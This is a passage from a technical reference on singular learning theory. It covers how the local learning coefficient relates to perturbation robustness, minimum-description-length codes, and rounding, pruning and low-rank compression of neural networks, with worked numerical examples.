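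Two points in the same basin can have the same λ but respond differently to weight noise. For the loss w1²w2⁴, λ is 1/4 at both the origin and (½, 0). Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each weight raises the expected loss by 3σ⁶ at the origin and by 0.75σ⁴ + 3σ⁶ at (½, 0), which is 26 times as much when σ = 0.1 (calculated for this reference).

### The worst perturbation of a given size

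The most damaging perturbation of a given length points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. At a quadratic minimum, a perturbation of length at most ρ can raise the loss by up to ½ρ²h_max, where h_max is the largest curvature. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) defines average-case sharpness for neural networks as the expected increase in loss under Gaussian noise, and worst-case sharpness as the maximum increase over a ball of perturbations.

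When a network has many weights, the worst perturbation of a given length can raise the loss far more than an average one. Suppose there are 1,000 weights, and the loss at a minimum has curvature 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. A perturbation of length ρ in a random direction raises the loss by about ρ² on average, while the worst one raises it by 500ρ². If all the curvatures were 1, both increases would be 0.5ρ². The steep direction makes the worst-case increase 1,000 times larger, but λ = 500 in both basins (calculated for this reference).

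The next table compares the loss increases from all three kinds of perturbation, all calculated for this reference. The basin-fitted increases are for the square from −1 to 1.

| K | λ | Basin-fitted, t = 10⁴ | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | Worst case, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100w1² | 1/2 | 0.00005 | 1 | 1 |
| w1⁴ | 1/4 | 0.000025 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 0.000024 | 0.000003 | 0.00000015 |

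The loss increases differ by a factor of about 4 under basin-fitted perturbations and by a factor of more than 300,000 under Gaussian perturbations, where the valley 100w1² has the largest increase.

### Average damage and the chance of no damage

λ does describe one aspect of Gaussian noise, namely how often it does almost no harm. Fix σ and consider the probability that the noise raises the loss by no more than ε. This is the volume V(ε) again, except that the Gaussian density gives some points more weight than others. Lin proves that weighting by a smooth positive function leaves λ and m unchanged. As ε shrinks, the probability is therefore proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), provided that no equally good point within reach of the noise is more degenerate than w*.

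For the valley and the bowl, with σ = 0.1, the probabilities are as follows (calculated for this reference):

| Largest allowed rise in loss, ε | Bowl, w1² + w2² (λ = 1) | Valley, 100w1² (λ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 39% | 8.0% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0050% | 0.080% |

When the tolerance ε is small, a perturbation is more likely to keep the loss increase within ε in the valley than in the bowl, even though the average increase is 50 times larger in the valley. Most perturbations go up one of the valley's steep sides, and these determine the average. The few that point along the floor determine the probability of staying within ε.

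Sampling random perturbations would be a poor way to estimate λ in a real network. If λ = 10,000, the probability that a random perturbation raises the loss by less than ε falls by a factor of about 2^10,000 when ε is halved, so in practice sampling would never find a nearly harmless perturbation. The average increase in loss is easy to measure, but λ does not determine it.

### What a low λ allows

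λ does limit how small the average cost can be. Of all the distributions with the same entropy (a measure of how spread out a distribution is), the one proportional to exp(−tK) has the lowest average loss, by a standard result in statistical physics. Let S be the entropy in nats, so that e^S is the effective volume over which the perturbations spread. When m = 1, the lowest possible average excess loss is proportional to e^(S/λ) for small losses. To halve it, one has to shrink the effective volume by a factor of 2^λ.

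Gaussian noise on d weights has an effective volume proportional to σ^d, so the average increase in loss can't fall faster than σ^(d/λ) as σ shrinks. At a regular minimum, d/λ = 2 and the increase is proportional to σ². For the two-weight losses w1⁴ and w1²w2⁴, λ = 1/4 and the limit is σ⁸, but the increase falls only as σ⁴ and σ⁶ respectively. For the two-weight loss 100w1², the limit is σ⁴, but the increase falls only as σ² and has a large coefficient (derivation made for this reference). A low λ therefore allows the loss to be very insensitive to small noise, but doesn't guarantee this for any particular kind of noise.

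A network with a low LLC is robust to perturbations that adapt to its basin. This doesn't imply robustness to perturbations of a fixed size and shape, such as random hardware errors or, roughly, the error from rounding every weight to the same grid. For these, the Hessian trace or a direct noise test is more informative.

### The case for using λ anyway

The Hessian trace also has a weakness, because it depends on how the network is parametrized. The rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues applies to noise as well. For the two equivalent settings of a·ReLU(bx) compared earlier, small Gaussian noise raises the loss by about 2σ² at (1, 1) and 100σ² at (10, 0.1), while λ is the same at both. The 50-fold difference means little unless there is a reason to care about noise in one particular set of coordinates.

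We can remove this ambiguity without using λ by making the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* In the example, the loss then rises by about 2σ² at both points. But this noise still doesn't match the basin's shape. For example, a weight that equals zero receives no noise, however steep the loss is in that direction (calculated for this reference).

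A better reason to use λ is that many changes to a network's weights are chosen to keep the loss low. An engineer compressing a network can store the sensitive weights precisely and the insensitive ones coarsely, then train the network a little more to repair the damage. How far such a procedure can compress the network depends on how much the weights can vary within the basin overall, which λ measures more closely than ½σ² tr H does. How closely λ matches depends on the procedure, since few practical methods can exploit a curved or cross-shaped region of good weights.

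The size of the perturbations matters too. Cheng and colleagues tested how well sixteen pairs of measures, each a sharpness measure with a complexity measure, explain the gap between training and test loss. Sharpness at a larger noise scale often explained much more of the gap than sharpness in the limit of zero noise, and the scale usually mattered far more than the choice between the Hessian trace and the largest curvature. They did not test the LLC, but the exact λ is also defined by a limit, so it could miss the same information.

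The identity λ ≈ t × average excess loss gets around this problem because we can compute its right-hand side at any t. For the basin with ten stiff weights and 990 soft ones, where λ = 500, the product is 5.03 at t = 10⁴, 256 at t = 10⁸ and 500 at t = 10¹⁰ (calculated for this reference). At t = 10⁴ the soft weights move freely across their whole range and add almost nothing to the loss, so 5.03 is more useful than 500 to anyone who can tolerate an excess loss of 0.0005. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) describes the inverse temperature as a "resolution dial" for this reason, and shows, under assumptions about the network's gradients, that LLC estimates for language models are insensitive to sufficiently weak patterns in the data. An estimate of λ is therefore most useful as a measure of robustness when reported with its nβ, and comparisons between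 networks should use the same nβ.

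## The coefficient as a description length

The number of bits needed to locate near-optimal weights is also the length of a message that describes them. The sender can choose any point in the near-optimal region, so a larger region allows a shorter message.

The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses this to compare models. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, and Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarize it as the view that the shortest description of a data set provides the best explanation of it. In Rissanen's original two-part code, a sender transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the help of that model. An outcome with probability p takes −log p nats to encode (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Kraft's inequality guarantees that a decodable code with these lengths exists, up to rounding, for any set of probabilities that sum to at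 most 1. Encoding n data points with the network at w therefore takes nL_n(w) nats, which is n times the training loss. A more elaborate model can shorten this second part but lengthens the first.

### Flat minima and short messages

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied this principle to neural networks. In its setup, a sender knows the inputs and the correct outputs, a receiver knows only the inputs, and both know the architecture. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, which the receiver uses to correct the network's outputs.

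Hinton and van Camp pointed out that sending every weight with the same high precision wastes bits when the predictions barely depend on some of them. They trained a Gaussian distribution for each weight instead of a single value. A wide distribution takes fewer bits to send, but it makes the network's errors larger, so the errors take more bits. Training balances the bits needed for the weights against the bits needed for the errors.

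Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, instead looked for the largest box around each solution, with edges parallel to the weight axes, in which the network's outputs stay almost the same. To transmit a weight, the sender repeatedly halves the range of its possible values and uses one bit to indicate which half contains it, stopping when the remaining interval fits inside the box. Halving the box's width in one direction adds one bit, so the total description length is minus the logarithm of the box's volume, plus a constant.

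They also built a training algorithm that looks for large boxes. In one test, ten pairs of networks learned from 200 noisy examples to tell whether a point's x-coordinate was positive. The networks trained the ordinary way had test error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier. For those trained with the new algorithm, the gap was at most 0.25 points, and only one of the 20 hidden neurons remained active.

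Both methods describe each weight separately, which is inefficient when a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. Take K = (w1 − w2)² on the square from −1 to 1, with a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶. The near-optimal region is a diagonal strip with an area of about 0.004, and locating it takes 10 bits. The largest box that fits inside the strip around the origin has an area of only 10⁻⁶ and takes 22 bits to locate. As ε shrinks, the number of bits grows like log(1/ε) for the box and ½ log(1/ε) for the strip, where ½ is the value of λ (calculated for this reference). Independent Gaussian noise on the two weights has the same problem. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that in singular models such independent approximations give a different coefficient of log n from the exact Bayesian calculation.

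### The classical cost of a weight

For a regular minimum, we can work out how precisely to send each weight. Suppose the loss has curvature h along a weight and the sender rounds this weight with an error of about δ. Stating the weight takes log(1/δ) nats, plus a constant, and the error adds ½nhδ² nats to the description of the data. The sum is smallest when δ = 1/√(nh), and the weight then takes ½ log n + ½ log h nats, plus a constant. With d weights, the total is (d/2) log n, plus terms that don't depend on n (derivation made for this reference).

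More data justify more precise weights, because the same error in a weight affects the encoding of every data point. At n = 10⁶ data points, each weight takes about 10 bits.

Grünwald and Roos give the general result for sufficiently regular models, including the normal and Poisson families. Several kinds of code have a length within a constant of the best fit's code length plus (d/2) log n, provided the estimated parameters stay in a bounded region away from the edges of the parameter space. For a Bayesian code, the constant includes half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. At a singular minimum this logarithm is undefined, just as log det H is. The (d/2) log n term is also too large there, since it assigns 10 bits to a weight that has no effect on the outputs.

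### A code based on volume

Urdshals and colleagues construct a two-part code that doesn't need a regular model. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the architecture, the region W of allowed weights, a tolerance ε and a finite grid of probability distributions. The grid is made of distributions because two weight settings that give the same distribution are interchangeable for encoding data. Every distribution the network can represent must lie within a KL divergence of ε from some grid point.

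Each grid point receives a code word of length

log(Vol(W)/V*(ε)),

where V*(ε) is the volume of the weights whose distributions lie within ε of that grid point. This is the information needed to locate that set of weights inside W. A distribution that the architecture can produce in many ways gets a short code word, and one that requires finely tuned weights gets a long one.

The sender finds the distribution in the model that gives the data the highest probability, moves to the nearest grid point, and transmits that grid point's code word, followed by the data encoded with the grid point's distribution. The redundancy R_n is the length of this message minus the length that a sender who knew the true data distribution q could achieve. It is the sum of the code word's length and the extra length from encoding the n data points with the grid point instead of q.

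The tolerance ε determines how the total description length divides between the code word and the data. Suppose, to simplify, that the code word takes λ log(1/ε) nats and the data take an extra nε nats. The sum is smallest at ε = λ/n (calculated for this reference), so the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. Urdshals and colleagues set ε = a/n for a constant a, and they explain why other rates are worse. If the tolerance shrinks faster than 1/n, the code word gets longer but the encoded data get no shorter, because even the best-fitting distribution is about 1/n away from q in KL divergence. If the tolerance is g(n)/n for some growing g(n), the encoded data can get longer by an amount proportional to g(n), while the code word gets shorter only by an amount proportional to log g(n).

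The rest of the proof shows that everything except the volume term stays bounded as n grows. With ε = a/n, the chosen grid point lies within about 1/n of q, so its expected extra code length over n data points is bounded. The actual extra length varies randomly around this expectation, but its variance per data point is also proportional to 1/n, so the total deviation stays bounded.

The remaining difficulty is that V*(ε) belongs to a grid point that depends on the data, whereas the volume law applies to the region around q. Urdshals and colleagues assume that the model gives every possible outcome at least some fixed minimum probability. KL divergence then behaves like a squared distance, up to constant factors. The region around the grid point therefore contains a region around q and lies inside a larger one, and their tolerances differ only by constant factors, which don't affect the exponent.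 Substituting ε = a/n into the volume law gives the theorem:

R_n = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1).

The O(1) term is random, but with high probability it stays bounded as n grows. At a regular minimum, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the theorem reduces to the classical description length.

The next table compares this formula with the exact description length needed to locate the near-optimal region for four losses on the square, at n = 10⁶ and ε = 1/n (all calculated for this reference).

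| K | λ | m | Exact cost (bits) | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 20.3 | 19.9 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| w1²w2² | 1/2 | 2 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

At n = 10⁶, the leading term is about 20 bits per unit of λ, or about 1,000 bits for a solution with λ = 50 and 10,000 bits for one with λ = 500. A thousand times as much data adds about 10 bits per unit of λ.

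The O(1) term is constant only with respect to n, so it can be large in practice. In the simplified calculation above, using the best tolerance λ/n instead of 1/n shortens the description for λ = 500 from about 10,000 bits to about 6,200. The leading term can be off by much more when many directions are nearly flat. The basin with ten stiff weights and 990 soft ones also has λ = 500, so its leading term at n = 10⁴ is about 6,600 bits. But locating the near-optimal region at ε = 1/n takes only about 75 bits, because the soft weights hardly matter at that tolerance (calculated for this reference).

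### The same length without a grid

A Bayesian code also avoids the need to choose a grid point. The sender and receiver both average the network's predictions over all the weights in W, weighted by a prior, and the sender encodes the data with this average. The message length is called the Bayes free energy. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* gives it as nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, where w₀ is an optimal choice of weights. The terms that grow with n are the same as in the two-part code.

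The Bayesian version also explains the logarithm simply. Suppose the sender transmits the data one point at a time and updates the average after each. After k points, the expected loss on the next one is about λ/k above the minimum, by Watanabe's result for Bayesian learning. Adding λ/k for every k up to n gives a total excess of about λ log n. For a million data points, about half of this excess comes from the first thousand, when the average is based on little data (derivation made for this reference).

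λ therefore has a different weight in compression and in prediction. According to *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022), the expected code length exceeds the minimum by λ log n, while n times the expected loss on new data exceeds it by only λ. The paper concludes that one cannot optimize both at once, so the model with the shortest code may not predict best.

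### From the whole model to one minimum

The λ in the theorem is Watanabe's original coefficient for the whole region W, but a trained network is at one particular minimum w*, which may not be global.

Urdshals and colleagues bridge this gap with an argument they describe as less formal. They apply the volume law near w*, with the local coefficient λ(w*), to estimate how finely one must round the weights. The next section examines this step.

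The Bayesian code offers a more precise route. *Patterning* gives the free energy of a small neighbourhood U around w* as

nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*) − 1) log log n + O(1).

If the sender and the receiver agree to use only the weights in U, this is the length of their message. If the receiver doesn't know where U is, the sender must also transmit its location, which adds log(Vol(W)/Vol(U)) nats when the prior is uniform. This extra length doesn't grow with n, so the coefficient of log n remains λ(w*), but it can be very large. In a network with a million weights, a neighbourhood one tenth as wide as W in every direction takes 3.3 million bits to locate (calculated for this reference).

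λ(w*) log n is therefore a poor estimate of the total number of bits needed to transmit a large network. It is more useful for comparing two minima in the same architecture, because the cost of locating U cancels if both neighbourhoods have the same volume.

### Loss against λ as the data grow

The leading terms of the code length for a minimum, nL + λ log n, grow at different rates. Suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 100. The second saves 0.01 nats on every data point, but its weights cost an extra 90 log n nats to describe. Their code lengths in nats are as follows (calculated for this reference):

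| n | Loss 0.50, λ = 10 | Loss 0.49, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 1,181 |
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,821 |
| 104,000 | 52,116 | 52,115 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,138 | 491,382 |

The simpler solution gives the shorter code until n is about 104,000. After that, the more complex one does, because its lower loss shortens the code by more than its higher λ lengthens it. If the losses differed by only 0.001, the crossover would be at about 1.26 million data points. If the losses were equal, the solution with the lower λ would have the shorter code at every n, apart from the lower-order terms. Those terms can also move a crossover. In the example, adding a constant 100 nats to the more complex solution's code would delay the crossover by about 11,000 data points.

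Regular models of a given size have no such trade-off in their leading terms, because all their minima have the same λ. Statisticians usually face it when they choose between models with different numbers of parameters, but Urdshals and colleagues observe that in a singular model it can occur within a single architecture. A Bayesian learner makes the same trade-off, and its preferred weights jump from one region to another as n passes the crossover, which researchers call a phase transition. Urdshals and colleagues cite a toy network in which Chen, Lau and others observed the loss falling as the LLC rose, both when a Bayesian learner received more data and when gradient descent ran for more steps on a fixed data set.

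The theory explains only the Bayesian case. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the number of data points n as training time. They study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data until its performance suddenly improves after much more training. The data set stays the same, so n cannot explain the timing. They use λ to rank the solution that memorizes the data and the one that generalizes. In their account, the training dynamics determine when the network moves from one to the other.

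### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that a short code exists but gives no practical way to build one. Assigning the code words would require constructing a grid over all the distributions the network can represent and computing a volume for each grid point, and nobody can do either for a network of useful size. The probabilities that Urdshals and colleagues assign to the grid points are also only approximate. A valid code needs probabilities that sum to at most 1, and theirs may sum to more because the regions around neighbouring points can overlap. They argue that careful spacing makes the discrepancy small. Overlap that stays bounded as ε shrinks would add only a constant to the message length.

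Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, tested practical codes for neural networks. Variational codes, which descend from Hinton and van Camp's noisy weights, compressed surprisingly poorly, perhaps partly because the noise on different weights is independent, as in the example of the diagonal strip. A simpler method, the prequential code, worked much better. The sender encodes a first block of labels with an untrained network, trains on that block, uses the trained network to encode the next block, and so on. The receiver repeats the same training after decoding each block, so the sender never transmits any weights.

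In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure how much longer this code is than the code for the labels under the fully trained network. On two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between this excess length and the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9. For a Bayesian learner, the excess length would be about λ log n. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so the excess length for a trained network can differ from that value.

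The theorem also assumes that the data points are independent, but the words in a text are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues call this a severe theoretical weakness for applications to language. For pretraining, they treat each chunk of text that fills the model's context window as one data point, since training treats the chunks as independent, so n counts chunks instead of words. They caution that the framework doesn't yet explain what a model gains from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

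The proof also allows the bounded term to be large for language models. Its constants depend on the smallest probability that the model gives to any outcome, which is at most one divided by the number of outcomes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one token per data point, the proof allows the volumes around the grid point and around q to differ enough to change the code length by about 21λ nats, while λ log n is only about 14λ at n = 10⁶. If each data point is a chunk of 2,048 tokens, the allowed change is about 44,000λ (calculated for this reference). The actual difference may be far smaller, but the proof alone does not guarantee that λ log n is the largest part of the complexity penalty for a language model trained on a realistic amount of data.

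The assumption that some setting of the weights reproduces q exactly is easier to relax, at least for the Bayesian code. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) proves that an average of the loss over sampled weights has the same asymptotic expansion as the free energy, even for singular models that cannot represent q. The extra length compared with a sender who knows q then includes a part proportional to n, because even the best weights have a higher loss than q. The λ log n term measures only the additional length from having to learn those weights. Grünwald and Roos add that when every model is wrong, MDL and Bayesian methods can perform suboptimally unless modified.

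Finally, the code length doesn't include the architecture, because the receiver already has it. In Lau and colleagues' one-weight model, at n = 10⁶, the leading term of the code length is about 10 bits for the simple function and only about 1.2 bits for the random lookup table (calculated for this reference). The table takes so few bits because the sender and the receiver both already have a copy of it. If the architecture had to be sent too, the lookup table would take far more bits.

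## What the code length implies for rounding, pruning and low-rank factorization

Nobody can build the two-part code behind λ log n for a useful network, so engineers shrink networks in simpler ways, by rounding each weight to a coarse grid, setting some weights to zero, or replacing a large matrix with a product of smaller ones. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that λ determines how coarse the grid can be. The argument has a gap that appears even with two weights.

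### The bits-per-weight formula

Suppose a computer stores each of the d weights on a grid with spacing h. All the points that round to the same grid point form a cell, whose volume is proportional to h^d. Rounding is certain to keep the excess loss within ε if the entire cell containing w* lies inside the near-optimal region. Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a weaker one, which they call a surrogate: the volume of the cell must not exceed the volume of the region. By the volume law, without its constant c, this means

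h^d ≤ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The coarsest allowed grid makes the two sides equal. A grid with spacing h has about 1/h levels per weight, so one weight takes about log₂(1/h) bits. Taking logarithms and dividing by d gives

b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight,

plus a correction of order (log log 1/ε)/d that comes from the multiplicity. At a regular minimum λ/d = ½, so each halving of the tolerance costs half a bit per weight. At a singular minimum the formula promises a saving. With λ/d = 1/20 and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, for example, it gives half a bit per weight instead of five.

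### Equal volume does not mean that the cell fits

If K = w1² on the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, and ε = 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001), then λ = ½ and d = 2, so the formula gives 2.5 bits per weight. Using b bits for a weight divides its range into 2^b equal intervals, and rounding the weight to the middle of its interval moves it by at most 2^(−b). If we allow fractional bits, 2.5 bits per weight gives square cells with sides of about 0.354 and an area of 0.125.

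The near-optimal region also has an area of exactly 0.125, but it is a strip 2 units long and 0.0625 wide. The square cell extends past the strip on both sides, so rounding w1 can raise the loss to 2⁻⁵, 32 times the tolerance. Keeping w1 inside the strip takes 5 bits. A uniform grid then gives w2 5 bits too, for a total of 10. Only a code that uses no bits for w2 reaches the formula's total of 5.

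The next table shows the same test for other losses, with w* at the centre of its cell and ε = 2⁻¹⁰. It compares the total number of bits the formula gives for both weights with the fewest bits for which the cell fits inside the near-optimal region. All values were calculated for this reference.

| K | λ | Formula | Same precision for both weights | Separate precision for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
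| w1² + w2² | 1 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| w1² | 1/2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| (w1 − w2)² | 1/2 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Giving each weight its own precision closes the gap when the flat direction runs along one of the weight axes. It doesn't help with (w1 − w2)², whose low-loss region is a diagonal strip that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's boxes also fit badly. An efficient code has to store w1 − w2 precisely and w1 + w2 coarsely, and no choice of precisions for w1 and w2 can do that.

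A cell that fits inside the region can't have more volume than the region. So, apart from the constants it leaves out, the formula gives a lower limit on the number of bits needed to guarantee the tolerance, and a uniform grid may need far more. Suppose there are 1,000 weights and K is the sum of the squares of ten of them. Then λ = 5, and the formula gives 50 bits. Storing only the ten weights that matter takes about 67 bits, and storing all 1,000 on the same grid takes about 6,700. If 20 weights mattered instead of ten, λ and the formula's total would double, but the uniform grid would need only half a bit more per weight (calculated for this reference).

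The formula can't be taken literally for a large network. Urdshals and colleagues estimate LLCs in the hundreds for language models with millions to billions of weights, and describe these values as unrealistic. With λ = 500, a billion weights and the tolerance of ε = 0.5 used in their main experiments, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight. At most it could describe how the required precision changes with λ.

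### The average cost of rounding

So far we have required the tolerance to hold for the worst point in the cell. Typical rounding errors do less damage. If the grid step is Δ and a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two levels, rounding it to the nearest level gives an error with mean zero and variance Δ²/12. *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) models rounding errors this way and assumes that they are independent. Substituting this variance into the formula for Gaussian noise, ½σ² tr H, gives an expected loss increase of

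(Δ²/24) tr H.

The errors don't have to be Gaussian, because only their variance enters the second-order calculation. *Q-PACE* (Volkova, Ansaripour and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a network whose layers have different error variances, with a remainder that depends on the cube of the error's size. For a quadratic loss there is no remainder, as *LOTION* (2025) shows for randomized rounding, which moves each weight up or down at random so that the average is correct. *A Statistical Framework for Low-bitwidth Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the variance of randomized rounding as p(1 − p)Δ², where p is the weight's fractional position between two levels. Averaged over all positions, this is Δ²/6, so the expected loss increase is (Δ²/12) tr H, twice that of rounding to the nearest level (calculated for this reference).

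If the weights range from −1 to 1, we can solve for the number of bits at which rounding to the nearest level raises the loss by ε on average:

b = ½ log₂(1/ε) + ½ log₂(tr H / 6).

For K = w1² and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, this is 4.2 bits per weight, slightly below the 5 bits that guarantee the tolerance. The expression doesn't contain λ. Wherever tr H is positive and the quadratic approximation holds, halving the tolerance adds half a bit per weight, however small λ/d is (derivation made for this reference).

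Volkova and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on language models trained at low precision. They added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time and measured how quickly the loss rose, which gives an estimate of ½ tr H for that layer. The sum of these sensitivities, each multiplied by the layer's squared rounding error, tracked the actual loss increase almost linearly, with a correlation of at least 0.97. The size of the prediction was less reliable, since the slope was about one half when they used measured rounding errors instead of a simple formula for them.

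They then used the sensitivities to decide which layers should get more bits. On a 500-million-weight model with an average of 5.5 bits per weight, their allocation recovered 80% of the loss gap between uniform 4-bit and uniform 8-bit training. A common rule that gives extra precision to the last layers recovered 14%. So separate precisions help in practice too, though their method still uses one precision per layer.

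The trace formula assumes that the errors on different weights are unrelated, so a method that chooses them together can do better. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) approximates the loss increase by the sum of squared errors, each weighted by the matching diagonal entry of the Hessian. Under that approximation, rounding every weight to the nearest level is always best. *Up or Down?* (2020) points out that the off-diagonal entries often make rounding to nearest a poor choice.

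For example, take K = (w1 + w2 − 0.8)² at w1 = w2 = 0.4. Rounding both weights to the nearest whole number gives (0, 0) and a loss of 0.64, while rounding one up and the other down gives (1, 0) and a loss of 0.04 (calculated for this reference). Rounding the weights together can use a diagonal flat direction, which setting each weight's precision separately can't. In a real network, *Up or Down?* found that 48 of 100 randomly sampled rounding choices performed better than rounding to the nearest level.

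### Rescaling a ReLU neuron

Two settings of the weights that compute the same function can also respond differently to rounding. Dinh and colleagues rescaled whole ReLU layers, and *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that the same rescaling works for each hidden neuron separately. This rescaling changes neither the network's function nor λ.

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) studies the behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the original trained network. Rescaling the weights by a diagonal matrix D changes the Hessian of this loss from H to D⁻¹HD⁻¹. The Hessian's rank stays the same, but its eigenvalues generally change.

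For the equivalent settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of a·ReLU(bx), the Hessian traces were 4 and about 200. With a grid step of 0.01, the expected loss increase from rounding is about 0.00002 for a trace of 4 and 0.0008 for a trace of 200. With a step of ¼, rounding leaves (1, 1) unchanged, but it turns the 0.1 in (10, 0.1) into 0, which switches the neuron off and gives K = 1 (calculated for this reference).

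Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, found a similar problem in MobileNetV2, a small image classifier. In some layers, the weights differed greatly in size from one output channel to another. If one channel's weights range from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5, an 8-bit grid that covers both rounds every weight in the smaller channel to zero. Rounding the network to 8 bits reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 71.70% to 0.11%, close to chance.

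Nagel and colleagues then rescaled the channels so that the ranges in consecutive layers matched. Full-precision accuracy stayed at 71.70%, and 8-bit accuracy rose to 69.91%. They rounded the activations (the neurons' outputs) as well as the weights, so weight rounding may not account for the whole difference. *Same, Same But Different* (2019) also rescales channels to reduce rounding noise. A measure that depends only on λ would have the same value before and after the rescaling.

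How much this matters depends on the number format. In floating-point formats, the rounding error is roughly proportional to the weight. Volkova and colleagues show that the expected loss increase then depends on the square of each weight times the loss curvature along that weight. Rescaling leaves this product unchanged. It also made no difference with the weight-proportional noise that Cheng and colleagues used.

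### Deleting weights and neurons

A degenerate basin contains many points with equally low loss, and some of these points may have weights that are zero. Pruning sets weights to zero, but doesn't necessarily move the network to one of those points.

Suppose two neurons have identical incoming weights, so that only the sum of their outgoing weights w1 and w2 matters, and let the loss be K = (w1 + w2 − 1)². At w1 = w2 = ½, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves K at zero. Because K is flat in this direction, λ = ½ and one of the two weights is redundant. Setting w1 to zero and leaving w2 at ½ still raises K to ¼, but refitting w2 moves it to 1 and brings K back to zero.

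The increase in loss from deleting a weight also depends on the position in the valley. At (1, 0), deleting w2 leaves the loss unchanged, while deleting w1 without refitting raises it by 1. λ is ½ at all of these points (calculated for this reference).

Matveev and colleagues measured how much redundancy pruning misses in small ReLU networks. They trained "student" networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to copy a "teacher" network with ten, using data the teacher generated. For each student, they computed the Hessian of the behavioural loss and counted how many of its steepest directions they had to keep for the network to reach a given performance. Each added neuron, with its 21 weights, required 10.8 more directions below the teacher's width but only 1.7 more above it.

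Three one-shot pruning methods showed no such slowdown and kept more and more weights as the students grew wider. One removed the smallest weights, another removed the weights with the least effect on the loss as estimated from the Hessian's diagonal, and the last removed whole neurons. Matveev and colleagues then refitted the output layer by least squares after each deletion. Neuron removal no longer kept more weights in wider students, but the two methods that delete individual weights still did. So part of the gap came from the lack of refitting, and the rest suggests that the redundant directions combine many weights.

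These results depend on the task and the tolerance. The number of directions kept growing with width at very strict tolerances, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The number of directions measures steepness at a finite tolerance and differs from λ. It also doesn't provide a compression method, because specifying one direction takes as many numbers as specifying the whole network.

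λ can also be high when pruning would work perfectly, because a neuron that can be deleted still contributes to it. In the one-neuron tanh network with a constant target, λ was 1 with the neuron and ½ without it. The difference comes from the outgoing weight, which must stay within about √ε of zero, so the code must still specify it. With 100 such neurons, all with different randomly chosen incoming weights and biases, λ = 50.5. Deleting all 100 neurons leaves λ = ½ and doesn't change the loss. At n = 10⁶ the leading term of the code length is about 1,000 bits, most of which go towards specifying that 100 numbers are nearly zero (calculated for this reference).

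### Low-rank matrices

Low-rank factorization replaces a matrix with a product of thinner ones. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of terms, each a column times a row times a scale. The rank is the number of nonzero terms. Dropping the small terms leaves fewer numbers to store. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1 can be stored as 21 numbers (a column of ten, a row of ten and a scale) instead of 100.

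Now suppose a linear network has to learn such a map, from inputs that vary in all ten directions and with squared-error loss. Its λ depends on how the network stores the map (calculated for this reference, using a known exact formula for two-layer linear networks in the middle row):

| Form of the network | Weights | λ for a map of rank 1 | λ for a map of rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 10 × 10 matrix | 100 | 50 | 50 |
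| product of two 10 × 10 matrices | 200 | 40 | 50 |
| product of a column and a row | 20 | 9.5 | cannot represent it |

In the single matrix, changing any entry changes the output, so the minimum is regular and λ = 100/2, whatever the rank of the map. The singular value decomposition would still compress the rank-1 map to 21 numbers with no loss. In the product of a column and a row, multiplying one by a factor and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. The other 19 directions do change the output, so λ = 19/2.

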